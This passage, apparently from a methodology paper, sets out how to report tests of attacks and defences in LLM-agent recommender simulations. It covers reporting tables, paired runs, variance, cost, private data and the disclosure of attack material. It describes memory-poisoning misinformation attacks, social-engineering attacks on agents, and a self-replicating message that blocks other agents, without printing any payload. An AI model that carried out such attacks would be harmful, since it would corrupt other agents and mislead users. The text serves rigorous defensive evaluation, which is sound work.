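| Seeds and runs | 13 pairs of runs, 200 turns each; same users, attackers and schedule within a pair; seeds and schedules in attached files | Reruns of three pairs |
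| Judge | Model J, version of 11 February 2026; full prompt and rubric; provider's default settings; one call per memory; unreadable answers count as missing | 200 memories labelled by two people, half from each system |
| Metric | Contaminated benign users divided by 75, at turn 200 | Rate among exposed users; ranking quality; rate at every turn |
| Failed runs | One defended run crashed, so 12 pairs count; no unreadable verdicts | Cause of the crash |
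| Raw outputs | Every verdict | Every memory at every turn |
| Result | 41.2% without F, 33.9% with F; difference 7.3 points (95% interval 3.5 to 11.1) | Difference for each pair |

The minimum column lists information that the original team already has and that another team would need to repeat the test or recalculate the result. Entries in the other column need extra runs, human labelling or more storage, or might expose sensitive material. If the team can't find out a value, "unknown" is an acceptable minimum entry. For example, a provider may not publish its default temperature, and a reader should know that the team couldn't control it.

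Whether a item is necessary or only desirable in a report depends on the claim. Human labels are desirable if a team only wants to know whether its defence has an effect worth studying. They are necessary if the team claims that contamination is below a certain level, or if the defence rewrites memories in a way that could confuse the judge. Ranking quality is necessary if someone recommends the defence for a real shop.

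The report has a field for internet access because agents that can search the web could look up a book and reject a false description of it. Web pages also change, so a rerun a month later might give a different result even with the same seeds. Internet access is separate from the links between agents, and a report that calls both "connectivity" will confuse readers.

The entry on attackers states whether they adapted to the defence, because a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Real attackers can try a defended system, see what fails and change their method. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that defences usually do worse in tests that let attackers adapt. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

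The crashed run shows how to handle missing results in a paired design. Suppose the surviving undefended run in that pair had an ASR of 40%. The crashed defended run could have had any ASR from 0% to 100%, so the difference in that pair lies between a 40-point reduction and a 60-point increase. Including it gives an average reduction of between 2.1 and 9.8 points over the 13 pairs. The defence still reduces ASR on average in the worst case, but we can no longer be sure that the reduction is at least five points.

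### The cost of repeated runs

Repeating a whole simulation can take a lot of computation. With *k* = 2, each interaction in an AgentCF-style system takes about four calls to the agents' model: one to rank the items, two to rewrite their descriptions and one to update the user's memory. A run with 100 users and 200 turns therefore takes about 80,000 calls, excluding any calls to the judge. Computing demands also limit tests of single agents. Bounite and Iklassov tested no defences on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest agent they ran on their own hardware, because each run needs about 2,000 model calls on two graphics processors.

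A team can reduce the number of extra runs by repeating only part of the test. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), language-model attackers try to deceive agents in conversation, with 320 tasks for each model. The researchers ran two groups of tasks three times with three models that differed in vulnerability. The standard deviation of the attack success rate between runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1.

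That looks large because the groups are probably small. The percentages fit groups of 10 and 6 tasks, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 or 17 points. If the tasks are independent and the other tasks are about as noisy as these, the standard deviation of the overall rate across all 320 would be only 1 to 1.5 points. This supports the researchers' claim that their overall rates are stable, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate for a single group. GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 33.3% in all three runs on one group, but three identical results on about six tasks don't show that the rate never changes.

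A recommender team can't extrapolate from a few agents to a whole simulation in this way, because the agents influence one another, but it can choose which comparisons to repeat. The main tests by Hu and colleagues run six attacks and four defences at five connectivity settings each, which makes 50 combinations. Running each combination ten times would take 500 simulations. Running one attack ten times at *k* = 1 and ten times at *k* = 3 would take only 20, and would give a first idea of how large a difference between two single runs has to be to exceed run-to-run variation.

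The other combinations could remain single runs if the paper labels them as exploratory. Cost can justify having few runs, but the paper should still report how many there were. Most items in the minimum column take only the time needed to write them down.

### Private catalogues

A company that tests its own recommender usually can't publish its customers' histories, and may not want competitors to see its full catalogue. It can still disclose the number of users and items, both the average and the spread of interactions per item, the length of the descriptions, and how often the attackers' items reached the candidate list. It needs to merge small groups or round their counts so that nobody can identify a customer from the figures.

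Summary statistics let others judge whether a result might apply to their system, but not whether it is correct. The company can add a public check by running the same attack code on an open dataset, or on a synthetic catalogue with similar statistics. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* recommends labelling synthetic material in figure titles and captions as well as in the data files, so that readers don't mistake it for data from real use.

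An outside auditor could check the private result itself by rerunning the test on the company's premises. If the company published fingerprints of its data and raw results when it announced the result, the auditor could confirm that the files are the same ones. The same paper notes that matching fingerprints don't show that the test was well designed.

### Retired models

After a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody can rerun a test on it, however complete the record is. This matters less if the team treats its result as a dated finding about one version and keeps the raw outputs.

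A team can also run a smaller version of its test on a model with downloadable weights and report both results. Years later, another team could repeat the smaller test to check its own simulator. If its ASR is similar on that test but very different on a newer hosted model, the change of model is a more plausible explanation than a fault in the simulator. The ASRs needn't match exactly, because even downloadable models can give different verdicts on different servers.

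### Misuse of attack material

Publishing an attack could help someone use it, but the risk depends on which part the team publishes. Hu and colleagues plant obscure theatrical genres such as Letterist cinema in their misinformation tests, and knowing the genre gives an attacker almost no help. In another attack, they use a self-replicating message that blocks other agents. A working copy of that message is more dangerous because someone could paste it into a real system.

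A team can publish the harmless parts in full, along with the number and placement of attackers, the success criterion and every verdict. It can give the dangerous text only to researchers who apply for it, and publish a fingerprint of that text so they can check they have the right version. Withholding some attacks also prevents developers from training a defence on them.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the withheld material. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the program never delivered 39 of the 43 attacks, and the saved percentages did not show this. A log of whether the agent received each attack's planted text, and what it did next, would have exposed the fault without revealing the text. A team that keeps its attacks private should therefore release at least that log.
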